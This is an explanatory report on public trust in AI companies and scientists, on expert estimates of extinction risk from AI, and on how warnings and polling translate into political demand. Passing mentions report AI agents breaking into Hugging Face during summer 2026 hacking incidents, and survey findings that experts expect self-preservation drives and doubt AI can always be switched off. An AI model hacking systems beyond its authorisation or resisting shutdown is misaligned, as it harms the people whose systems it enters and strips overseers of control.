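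Participants made this association when the man had violated purity, for example by doing something disgusting, but not when he had been cruel or unfair. They also thought scientists valued knowledge above morality and could be dangerous.

A more direct measure produced a different result. In *The (im-)moral scientist?*, Rutjens, Niehoff and Heine (2022) asked 140 students in Amsterdam to rate how honest, sincere and trustworthy various people were, on a scale from 1 to 7. A typical scientist scored 5.10, compared with 4.87 for a religious person and 4.76 for an atheist. The difference between the scientist and the religious person could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the students considered scientists immoral. The earlier result seems to be about breaking taboos in the pursuit of knowledge rather than lying or hurting people.

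Attitudes to AI show a similar pattern. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 59% agreed that using AI in science and technology would cross boundaries that should never be crossed, but only 27% agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits, and about half disagreed. Many people evidently feel that a line is being crossed but don't want to forbid the work.

The Amsterdam students cared a great deal about who employed a scientist. After rating the typical scientist, about half rated one at a university and the others rated one in the pharmaceutical industry.

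| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Typical scientist | University scientist | Pharmaceutical scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, sincere and trustworthy | 5.10 | 5.74 | 4.12 |
| Competent, intelligent and skilful | 5.83 | 6.20 | 5.93 |

In the Amsterdam study, working for a company reduced a scientist's moral rating by 1.62 points but the competence rating by only 0.27. The FASS results for AI were similar, with competence suffering much less than trustworthiness, possibly because people picture an employee of OpenAI or Google when they hear "AI scientist" but someone at a university when they hear "scientist". To test this, researchers could tell half the participants that an AI scientist works for a university and the other half that she works for a company. The Amsterdam result is only weak evidence, because the sample was small and young, and drug companies have a bad reputation of their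 own.

### How little people trust the companies

In Pew Research Center's survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, as The Next Web reported. The 74% in the Quinnipiac poll is higher, perhaps because Quinnipiac asked about the leaders of AI companies instead of companies in general, and perhaps because the hacking incidents happened between the two polls.

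Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers trust in businesses that use AI, most of which do not make it. Only 27% of Americans trusted these businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

The names of particular companies produce large differences. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) describes a survey of 1,566 registered voters in May 2026. On average, voters with a positive view of Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft outnumbered those with a negative view by 20 points. For Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI, negative views outnumbered positive ones by 20 to 42 points. When the pollsters asked which of the eight they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none or were unsure,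 and the leader, Google, got 10%. (Veleonis is a consultancy that advises leaders on public opinion, so it benefits if companies think they have a problem with trust.)

Voters disliked the executives more than the companies. All eight executives had negative ratings, from −3 for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to −66 for Mark Zuckerberg, with Dario Amodei at −33 and Sam Altman at −51. Lahiri, in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, reports that a poll of 1,088 people by CNBC and Generation Lab, a company that surveys young Americans, also found majorities distrusting each of the nine AI leaders it asked about. Distrust ranged from 65% for Nadella to 81% for Alex Karp of the software company Palantir. Some respondents had probably never heard of Karp and may have meant only that they had no reason to trust him.

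These ratings may partly reflect a general dislike of business leaders. In Annenberg's panel in February 2025, only 30% trusted business leaders at least a moderate amount to act in the interest of people like them, compared with 70% for scientists. The figures for leaders of AI companies and tech companies in other surveys are similar, at 24% and 33%, so much of the distrust might exist even if these people worked in another industry.

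### What might explain the distrust?

Experts are far more optimistic about AI than the public, which at first seems to support the explanation that people distrust AI scientists and companies because they lack knowledge. Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions in 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to KIRO 7's *Everyday Americans are much more pessimistic about AI than the experts*, 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. More than three-quarters of the experts expected to benefit personally, compared with 24% of the public. eWeek reports that 47% of experts and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life.

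Knowledge is only one difference between the experts and the public. People who choose a career in AI probably liked the technology to begin with, and many earn a good living from it. Among the experts, only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 63% of men, and a difference in knowledge is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Like the public, the experts doubted that companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

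Education makes almost no difference to how dangerous people think AI is. Eom and colleagues found that 48% of people with a high-school education or less, 49% of those with some college and 48% of graduates considered AI very or extremely risky for society. Graduates were a little more likely to see large benefits (28% compared with 21%).

Trends over time don't fit the explanation either. The share of Americans who told Gallup that they knew at least something about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, but the share who thought it did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in the last year. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* found a similar pattern in Quinnipiac's polls. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who used AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose from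 44% to 55%.

People who use AI a lot do like it better, however. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* survey of June and July 2026 asked 1,320 adults what effects they expected over the next ten years:

| Share expecting a negative effect on | Did not use AI in the past month | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
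| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

The first row doesn't establish cause and effect, and neither did Chapman University's survey of fears. The other two rows are more revealing because they show that people who use AI almost every day are as worried about jobs and privacy as people who never use it. Using AI may show people that it works, but it gives them no reason to think companies will spare their jobs or protect their data.

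**Fear for jobs.** In the Gallup survey, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years. The share grew especially among people under 30, from 62% to 75%, and their trust in businesses fell sharply in the same year. This fits the idea that fear of unemployment causes distrust, though the same bad news could have caused both.

Worry about one's own job is a weaker explanation. In Annenberg's survey of February and March 2026, 29% of adults were worried that they might lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. The figure was 44% for people aged 30 to 49 but only 29% for those under 30, though the younger group was the most negative about AI's effect on the country. Of people aged 65 and over, 32% expected a negative effect, though most of them no longer worked. Some young people may fear that they will never get a first job, which a question about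 losing a job does not cover.

**Experience of social media.** Many Americans believe that social media companies promised to connect people and then harmed their children. They might reasonably expect the same from AI, especially when some of the same executives are involved. The voters' low opinion of Meta and Zuckerberg fits this explanation. But voters also disliked Anthropic, which has never run a social network, and liked Google, which owns YouTube. In the study by Walter and colleagues, people who used social media more had a slightly better opinion of AI scientists. The study didn't measure whether people regretted using social media, so this result does not refute the explanation.

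**Wealth and power.** People like Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft better than OpenAI and Anthropic, even though those four are among the richest companies in the world, so wealth alone doesn't explain the distrust of AI companies. Voters seem to forgive great wealth in a company that delivers parcels or makes a phone they enjoy using. They are less forgiving of top executives, and the surveys don't show whether the reason is the executives' money, politics or behaviour.

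One explanation for the distrust is that people feel they have little say in AI. Only 5% of the Americans in Quinnipiac's March poll thought organisations representing their interests were driving the development of AI, and 47% said they were not. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 29% agreed that generative AI systems, such as chatbots, are designed with the public's best interest in mind, while 42% disagreed. Pew found that both the public and the experts wanted more control over how AI affects their lives. This explanation fits the FASS results best, because it concerns whose interests and values AI serves rather than whether its makers are skilled.

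People's lack of say in what AI companies do is the hardest explanation for distrust to test, since "they don't represent me" may just mean "I don't trust them". An experiment could avoid this problem by describing the same AI company to everyone but telling some participants that an independent board, including members of the public, can stop its projects. If those participants trusted the company more, lack of say would be a cause of distrust and not only a description of it.

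### What follows for the deficit model

According to the deficit model, people who distrust a science need more information about it. The surveys suggest that a lack of information explains some of the distrust of AI itself, but little of the distrust of its makers. Someone who has never used AI may underestimate what it can do for them, and trying it might change their mind. But a company that publishes impressive results mainly shows that it is competent, which people already accept. If they doubt its intentions, more capable products could make them more uneasy. They may also discount what it says about safety, and some take its warnings for marketing.

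IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* argues that trust depends less on scientific literacy than on whether people believe a technology is safe, benefits society and is managed responsibly. Although most people cannot judge how a language model works, they can tell whether a company kept a promise or admitted a mistake, and knowing this could raise or lower their trust.

More trust is not always the right goal. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest. By that standard, a campaign that raised trust in a careless company would do harm. A person could understand the technology and still reasonably trust OpenAI less after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

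## Are warnings believed when experts disagree or stand to gain?

Studies of climate change and other subjects suggest that a claim becomes less convincing when people hear that experts disagree about it, but that giving a range instead of an exact number does little to weaken it. AI researchers disagree widely about the risk of extinction. In the latest round of the longest-running survey, half put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. In another large survey, only 3% named it as their main worry about AI. Companies that give warnings also face suspicion that they are advertising, but little research directly measures how much this weakens their warnings.

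### How far do AI researchers disagree?

Published p(doom) figures range from nearly 0 to nearly 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% and LeCun at less than 0.01%. Many people on such lists are famous for their views on this subject, so the lists are a poor guide to what ordinary researchers think.

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations, and AI Impacts kept 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The remaining respondents gave a median probability of 10%, and a mean of 18.3%, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe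 loss of human power.

The median doubled from 5% in 2023, but the mean rose only about two points from the 16.2% that Kestin and Soares cite. As in the Harvard survey, a small shift in answers near the middle can make the median jump, especially if many people answer exactly 5% or 10%.

The wording also affects the answers. AI Impacts gives each respondent one of three versions of its extinction question at random. In 2023 the median answer was 10% for the version that gave people's inability to control AI as the cause, and 5% for the other two. But a catastrophe caused by uncontrolled AI can't be more likely than a catastrophe caused by AI, because the second includes the first. Perhaps mentioning a way for the catastrophe to happen made it easier to imagine.

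Forecasts of progress seem to depend even more on how the question is asked. In the latest survey round, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and an even chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the difference between the questions probably explains much of the 56-year gap.

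The answer format may affect estimates even more. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, one group saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than the usual ones. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues in reply that someone whose real guess was one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. It adds that nobody seems to have replicated the result, and that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures.

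Definitions of catastrophe vary as well. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which 272 experts judged 24 risks from AI over several anonymous rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion, or severe damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so this 10% is hardly comparable to the 10% in the AI Impacts survey.

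The other complaint is that sceptics may choose not to answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many sceptics did the same, the results would overstate researchers' fear.

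Worried activists are unlikely to have produced the result of AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The invitation didn't mention risk, about 95% of those who started reached the end, and respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI had the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else. Some bias is still possible, and the response rate has since fallen from 15% to 10%. The latest round establishes only that about 760 of the nearly 20,000 people invited put the risk at 10% or more.

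Researchers are also divided about how fast AI should develop. In a survey in late 2024, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI developed more slowly over the next five years, 34% said faster and 29% said at the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Opinion may have shifted after the incidents of summer 2026, but the two surveys seem to have asked different questions.

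### Tools and agents

Severin Field surveyed 111 experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that certain beliefs tended to go together, which gives some idea of why they disagree. Some experts saw AI as a *controllable tool*. They thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an *uncontrollable agent* that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Field inferred these two views from correlations, so many experts may hold a mixture of both.

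Average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), varied by profession:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
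| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups differed little on whether AI would try to preserve itself, which is step four of the argument for loss of control. They differed much more on whether people could simply switch it off. But only about ten of the participants were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme in which Field did his study.

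Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Among experts familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. This is the deficit model applied to experts. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety, so the worry may come first. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

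### Why 10% and 3% don't conflict

According to *Visions, values, voices* (2025), a team at University College London (UCL) began surveying AI researchers in summer 2024 about their values and their hopes for the technology. More than 4,000 people in over 90 countries took part. The survey included the open-ended question "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes how she and her colleagues read and sorted 3,718 answers.

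| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Karanam calls the result "a clear corrective to the media hype". It does correct the idea that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but it doesn't show that they think extinction very unlikely, because respondents named their biggest worry and didn't estimate a probability.

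A group's median p(doom) can't be worked out from the share of its members who name extinction as their biggest worry, or the other way round. In an imaginary group of 100 researchers, everybody might put the chance of extinction at 10% but worry more about criminals using AI. The median p(doom) would be 10%, and nobody would name extinction. In a second group of 100, three people might be sure that AI will kill everyone and 97 sure that it won't. The median would then be zero, but 3% would name extinction.

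The AI Impacts survey itself supports this explanation. Asked about scenarios for the next 30 years, 83% of researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The figure for powerful AI with badly set goals was 46%. So researchers in both surveys tended to worry more about misinformation, even though half of those in one survey gave extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance.

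The 3.4% may also be slightly too low as a measure of concern about losing control of AI. Some of those counted under "alignment and control", and the 1% who mentioned human disempowerment, probably had a similar danger in mind. AI Impacts criticises the UCL survey for its 4% response rate and for not explaining clearly how the team chose whom to invite. Even if the true figure were two or three times 3.4%, only a minority would be worried about extinction.

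### Is a p(doom) a good way to warn people?

In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), the journalist Amanda Shendruk objects that these numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. She argues that Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%", for example, makes the claim seem more authoritative than it is. Some people who give such numbers partly agree. Hinton said that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable but that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

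The public has often seen the figure presented misleadingly. In March 2023, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers of the *New York Times* to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing. They based the comparison on the 2022 AI Impacts survey. Aircraft engineers can base their estimates on tests and crash records, while the AI researchers were guessing about machines that nobody had built. The comparison works better as an argument for caution, since few people would board a plane whose engineers had no idea whether it would fly.

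Words for probability mean different things to different people. In the 1950s the American intelligence officer Sherman Kent found that colleagues who had agreed on the phrase "serious possibility" meant anything from 20% to 80% by it. Paul Christiano's "meaningful risk", which Chivers reported, could be just as ambiguous. Speakers who give a number make their estimate clearer, but they also need to define doom, set a time limit and admit that the number is a guess.

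### What happens when people hear that experts disagree?

An audience can meet two kinds of uncertainty. A single expert may be unsure, or several experts may contradict each other. Both are large in AI. When Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, collected forecasts of AI progress, each kind accounted for roughly half of the variation. (Most of the forecasts also fell far short of what AI company leaders were saying about imminent superintelligence.)

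Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on communicating scientific uncertainty in 2020 and found that news of disagreement between experts usually made people less trusting or less convinced, while error ranges around an estimate usually did no harm. In the same year, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range around figures such as the unemployment rate reduced trust only slightly, while saying in words that the figure was uncertain reduced it more.

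Those ranges described measurement error. Nobody can measure the risk of extinction from AI, so "5 to 30%" would usually describe a spread of opinion, and an audience might react to it as it would to disagreement.

Climate communicators have had an easier task because most climate scientists agree about the main question. They often tell people that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change. In 2024, Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues published a test of this message on 10,527 people in 27 countries. The message raised people's estimates of how many scientists agree, and made them slightly more likely to believe in climate change and worry about it. It did not directly increase support for public action.

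The climate consensus message works by correcting people's tendency to underestimate how much climate scientists agree. AI experts have no comparable 97% agreement about extinction, and inventing such a figure would risk the trust that the method depends on. Experts agree more on modest claims. In Field's survey, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 72% of AI Impacts' respondents wanted more safety research. Either figure could serve as an honest consensus message if it were reported with the low response rate and not presented as agreement that disaster is likely.

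News reports can also distort how divided experts seem. In experiments published in 2016, Derek Koehler told people how many experts were on each side of various questions. Adding a comment from one expert on each side made it harder for people to tell questions on which most experts agreed from those on which they were evenly divided, even though people could still see the counts. A television debate between Hinton and LeCun could have a similar effect, by suggesting that researchers are either alarmed or dismissive when many are somewhere in between.

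### Do scientists lose credibility by warning?

In the best-known experiments on this question, experts usually lost little credibility. For *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, Vraga, Myers and colleagues (2018) showed 808 Americans an opinion piece by an invented scientist, Dr Dave Wilson. He warned about flu, severe weather, marijuana or climate change, and proposed no remedy. Participants rated nine of his qualities, such as honesty and expertise, on an eight-point scale.

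Wilson's credibility was 0.56 points lower when he warned about marijuana than when he warned about flu. It was 0.33 points lower for climate change than for flu, but only 0.08 points lower for climate change than for severe weather, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison with severe weather is fairer because Wilson was a meteorologist in both cases, whereas he worked in public health when he warned about flu.

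All four groups read a warning, so the experiment shows the effect of the warning's subject but not whether Wilson would have done better to say nothing. People also guessed at his politics. When he warned about marijuana, liberals took him for a conservative and found him less credible for it, while conservatives found him more credible. AI scientists have had less of this problem, since political ideology explained only 2% of the variation in views of them in 2025, though it could get worse if one party takes up the issue.

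In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues, partly the same team, tested whether advocacy harms a scientist's credibility. They had Dr Wilson post statements about climate change that ranged from reporting a finding to demanding a particular policy. His credibility clearly suffered only when he called for more nuclear power stations. By analogy, an AI scientist can probably call for some action without losing much credibility, but could lose more by proposing something the audience dislikes, such as a permanent ban.

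### The charge that warnings are marketing

Critics make two accusations against AI companies. The first is that talk of doom advertises their products by making the technology sound very powerful. In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue that both those who fear superintelligence and those who promise it exaggerate what the technology can do.

The second accusation is that companies want rules that would burden their competitors. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, said in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with free, openly available models. The same year, LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of "massive corporate lobbying". In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

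These critics have interests too. LeCun worked for Meta, which gave away its models and could have lost from limits on releasing them, and Ng and Sacks have invested in AI start-ups. Such interests don't make the critics or Amodei wrong.

The evidence on the companies is mixed. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models, which would suit a company that could afford the paperwork. But OpenAI also lobbied to soften the European Union's AI law and opposed a California safety bill in 2024, so it was hardly seeking every burden it could get. Altman had also called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, before he had an AI company. (He co-founded one ten months later.)

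A profit motive and a sincere fear can exist together. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this in 1983 with American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more when the shops were closed. Someone who found out about the bootleggers would have learned nothing about whether drinking was harmful.

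The strongest reply to the marketing charge is that many people who warn about AI do not work for AI companies. Bengio is a university professor, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Two-thirds of Field's respondents were academics. In the study of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only 4% of those who named their employer worked at a leading AI company. Portfolio notes that AI Impacts' survey probably also underrepresents people at such companies.

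Some insiders have taken risks to speak. Jacob Coxon quit his job at Anthropic, insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and said that executives try to sound sensible in the press but express more fear in private. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened departing employees in their exit papers with the loss of their shares unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after Vox reported them, and said it had never enforced them.

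Independent critics can still gain book sales, donations or fame, and some insiders keep their salaries while they warn. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that Palisade Research published with 12 current and former employees of AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and said he would leave if he did not think his work reduced the danger. His colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. Palisade admits that the group isn't representative, because it found people through its own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

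### How much should a warning change someone's mind?

Bayes' rule gives a way to think about this. A warning is evidence of danger only if the speaker would be less likely to give it when there was no danger:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if danger) / P(warning if no danger)

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is heading for catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 9. The numbers in this example are invented.

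| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 12% |
| Researcher who resigns | 1% | 0.2% | 5 | 36% |

The executive's warning is weak evidence because the executive is much more likely than the researcher to give one in both cases. The researcher loses a job by speaking out and would rarely do so without believing in the danger. After the researcher's warning, the odds become 5 to 9, which is a probability of 5/(5 + 9), or about 36%.

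If the marketing charge were completely true, the executive would be equally likely to warn whether or not there was danger. The ratio would be 1, so the listener's belief would stay at 10%. Showing that a warning is an advertisement removes it as evidence of danger but provides no evidence of safety.

The researcher's figure of 36% is too high for somebody who only reads about a resignation in the news. If AI companies employ 5,000 researchers and each has a 0.2% chance of resigning with a warning when there is no danger, about ten will do so anyway. Journalists will report at least one of these resignations almost regardless of whether the danger is real. The number of resignations is therefore the useful evidence, because the same assumptions predict about 50 if the danger is real.

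Resigning is also stronger evidence that a researcher is sincere than that they are well informed. A researcher who has seen alarming test results has information that outsiders lack. But one who left after thinking about the five-step argument has only shown that it convinced another intelligent person, and outsiders can judge that argument for themselves. Multiplying the ratios for ten colleagues who persuaded each other would also be a mistake, because their warnings are not independent.

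### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Older research suggests that people take a speaker's interests into account. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read a statement about the courts by either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal was persuasive when he argued for stronger courts, which was against his interest, but not when he argued for weaker ones. Like the criminal arguing for stronger courts, a researcher who resigns appears to act against his own interest. An executive who gives a warning is harder to place, since some listeners will think he is harming his business and others will think he is promoting it.

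Few published studies give people the same warning about AI and change only the speaker. Field came fairly close by randomly assigning experts to short texts by different writers, including Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The experts liked Russell's text best, but the texts differed as well as the writers, so his reputation may have played no part. The same problem affects Existential Risk Observatory's finding that items from trusted outlets tended to work better.

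The closest evidence on how a scientist's employer affects trust comes from the Amsterdam students, who thought a pharmaceutical scientist was much less honest than a university scientist but nearly as competent. If people see AI scientists the same way, they may accept that a company's researcher understands the danger but still question her motives for talking about it.

Distrust of AI companies does not seem to stop people from agreeing with them. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in September 2026. Seventy-three percent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and 69% had followed the news that those companies were calling for a slowdown. Fifty-five percent thought a slowdown would be good, and 13% thought it would be bad. Many of those in favor may have wanted a slowdown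 before any executive suggested it, so we can't tell from the poll whether the warnings persuaded anyone.

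## Does fear of AI turn into political demand?

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down and meet outside safety standards, but very few choose a candidate because of AI. In one poll after the November 2026 elections, AI ranked last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. Voters did act against data centers, the large computing sites that AI runs on, but they were more likely to complain about water, noise and electricity bills than about AI itself.

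### What people want, and what pollsters offer them

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, Americans chose among four options for what US AI companies should do. Forty-seven percent said the companies should slow down, and 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it.

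Support for a halt and resistance to one both seem higher in Politico's poll that month, which didn't offer slower development as an option. According to The Blaze, 48% wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted it to continue, and 22% didn't know. Many respondents who wanted slower development probably chose the pause. The word "pause" may also have increased support, since it sounds shorter than "stop".

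People also tend to pick a middle option when there is one. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, people split evenly between a $170 camera and a $240 one. When the researchers added a $470 camera, 57% chose the $240 one, now the middle option. "Slow down" may have had the same advantage in the Quinnipiac poll. Daniel Colson, who heads the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that wants more caution, said in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* (2024) that people in his own polling overwhelmingly wanted a third path between stopping AI and leaving companies free.

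The comparison includes three other polls. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports a 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a poll from December 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

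| Poll | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | Slow down or speed up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful or rapid development | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop, slow down, or two other options | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
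| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

A clear majority preferred caution in every poll except Politico's, which offered only a pause. The preference was already strong in 2023, so the incidents of 2026 did not create it. The share who want a complete stop is much harder to measure because it depends on the other options offered. CBS News summarised its September poll by saying that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

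People can agree to safety standards in a poll without giving anything up. Quinnipiac's question mentioned slower development, which many respondents wanted anyway, but not higher prices or a delayed medical treatment. People also disagree about who should write the rules. In the Fox News poll, 28% of voters chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry came first even though Americans have little trust in it, perhaps because some voters thought that only the companies understood the technology well enough.

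### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails for AI. This may overstate the issue's influence on elections, because the question gave no other information about the candidate, and real candidates also have positions on prices, health care and war.

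After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their vote. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

Earlier surveys had also found that people ranked AI low among important issues. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to raise public concern about AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. In Jain's survey a year later, even the voters who expected AI to cause extinction rarely put it among their two most important issues. The survey questions differ too much to measure a trend, but AI was far from the top each time, including after the summer's hacking incidents.

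Meanwhile, people were becoming more worried. In December 2025, 63% of voters told Fox News that they were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers feared technology could make their job obsolete, up 7 points in one year. Worry can therefore rise without making AI a leading political issue.

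The 1% probably understates how much AI mattered, because voters could give only one main reason. The exit poll in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. But when voters had to pick a single issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

Most issues get more support when voters rate each one than when they must choose only one. In an October Gallup survey where 1,057 registered voters could rate each issue separately, 50% called the economy extremely important to their vote, 50% said the same of health care and 47% of the war in Iran, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*.

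Issues also overlap, so a man who blames a data center for his electricity bill and a woman who expects AI to take her job may both name "the economy" as their top issue. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people often see AI as one of several forces that make life less secure, not as a separate problem. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, said in the discussion reported by Mills that the voters he met were less angry about any one effect of AI than about a world that was changing faster than they could control.

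### The Seismic Foundation's test

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which warnings about AI would make people take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

They used *maximum difference scaling*, or MaxDiff. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. These two choices settle five of the six possible pairs of messages, because the most compelling message beats the other three and the least compelling also loses to the middle two, so only the order of the middle two stays unknown.

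The simplest MaxDiff score for a message is

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

The 1,063 respondents answered 15,945 questions between them, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,540 times. If respondents had chosen a message as best 1,100 times and as worst 700 times, its score would be (1,100 − 700) / 3,540, or about 0.11. A score of zero would mean respondents chose the message as best and as worst equally often.

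Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also did very well. The three messages about children scored similarly, so the theme's success did not depend on a single message. Weapons of mass destruction came third. People more often picked messages from the other three themes as least compelling, and existential risk came last.

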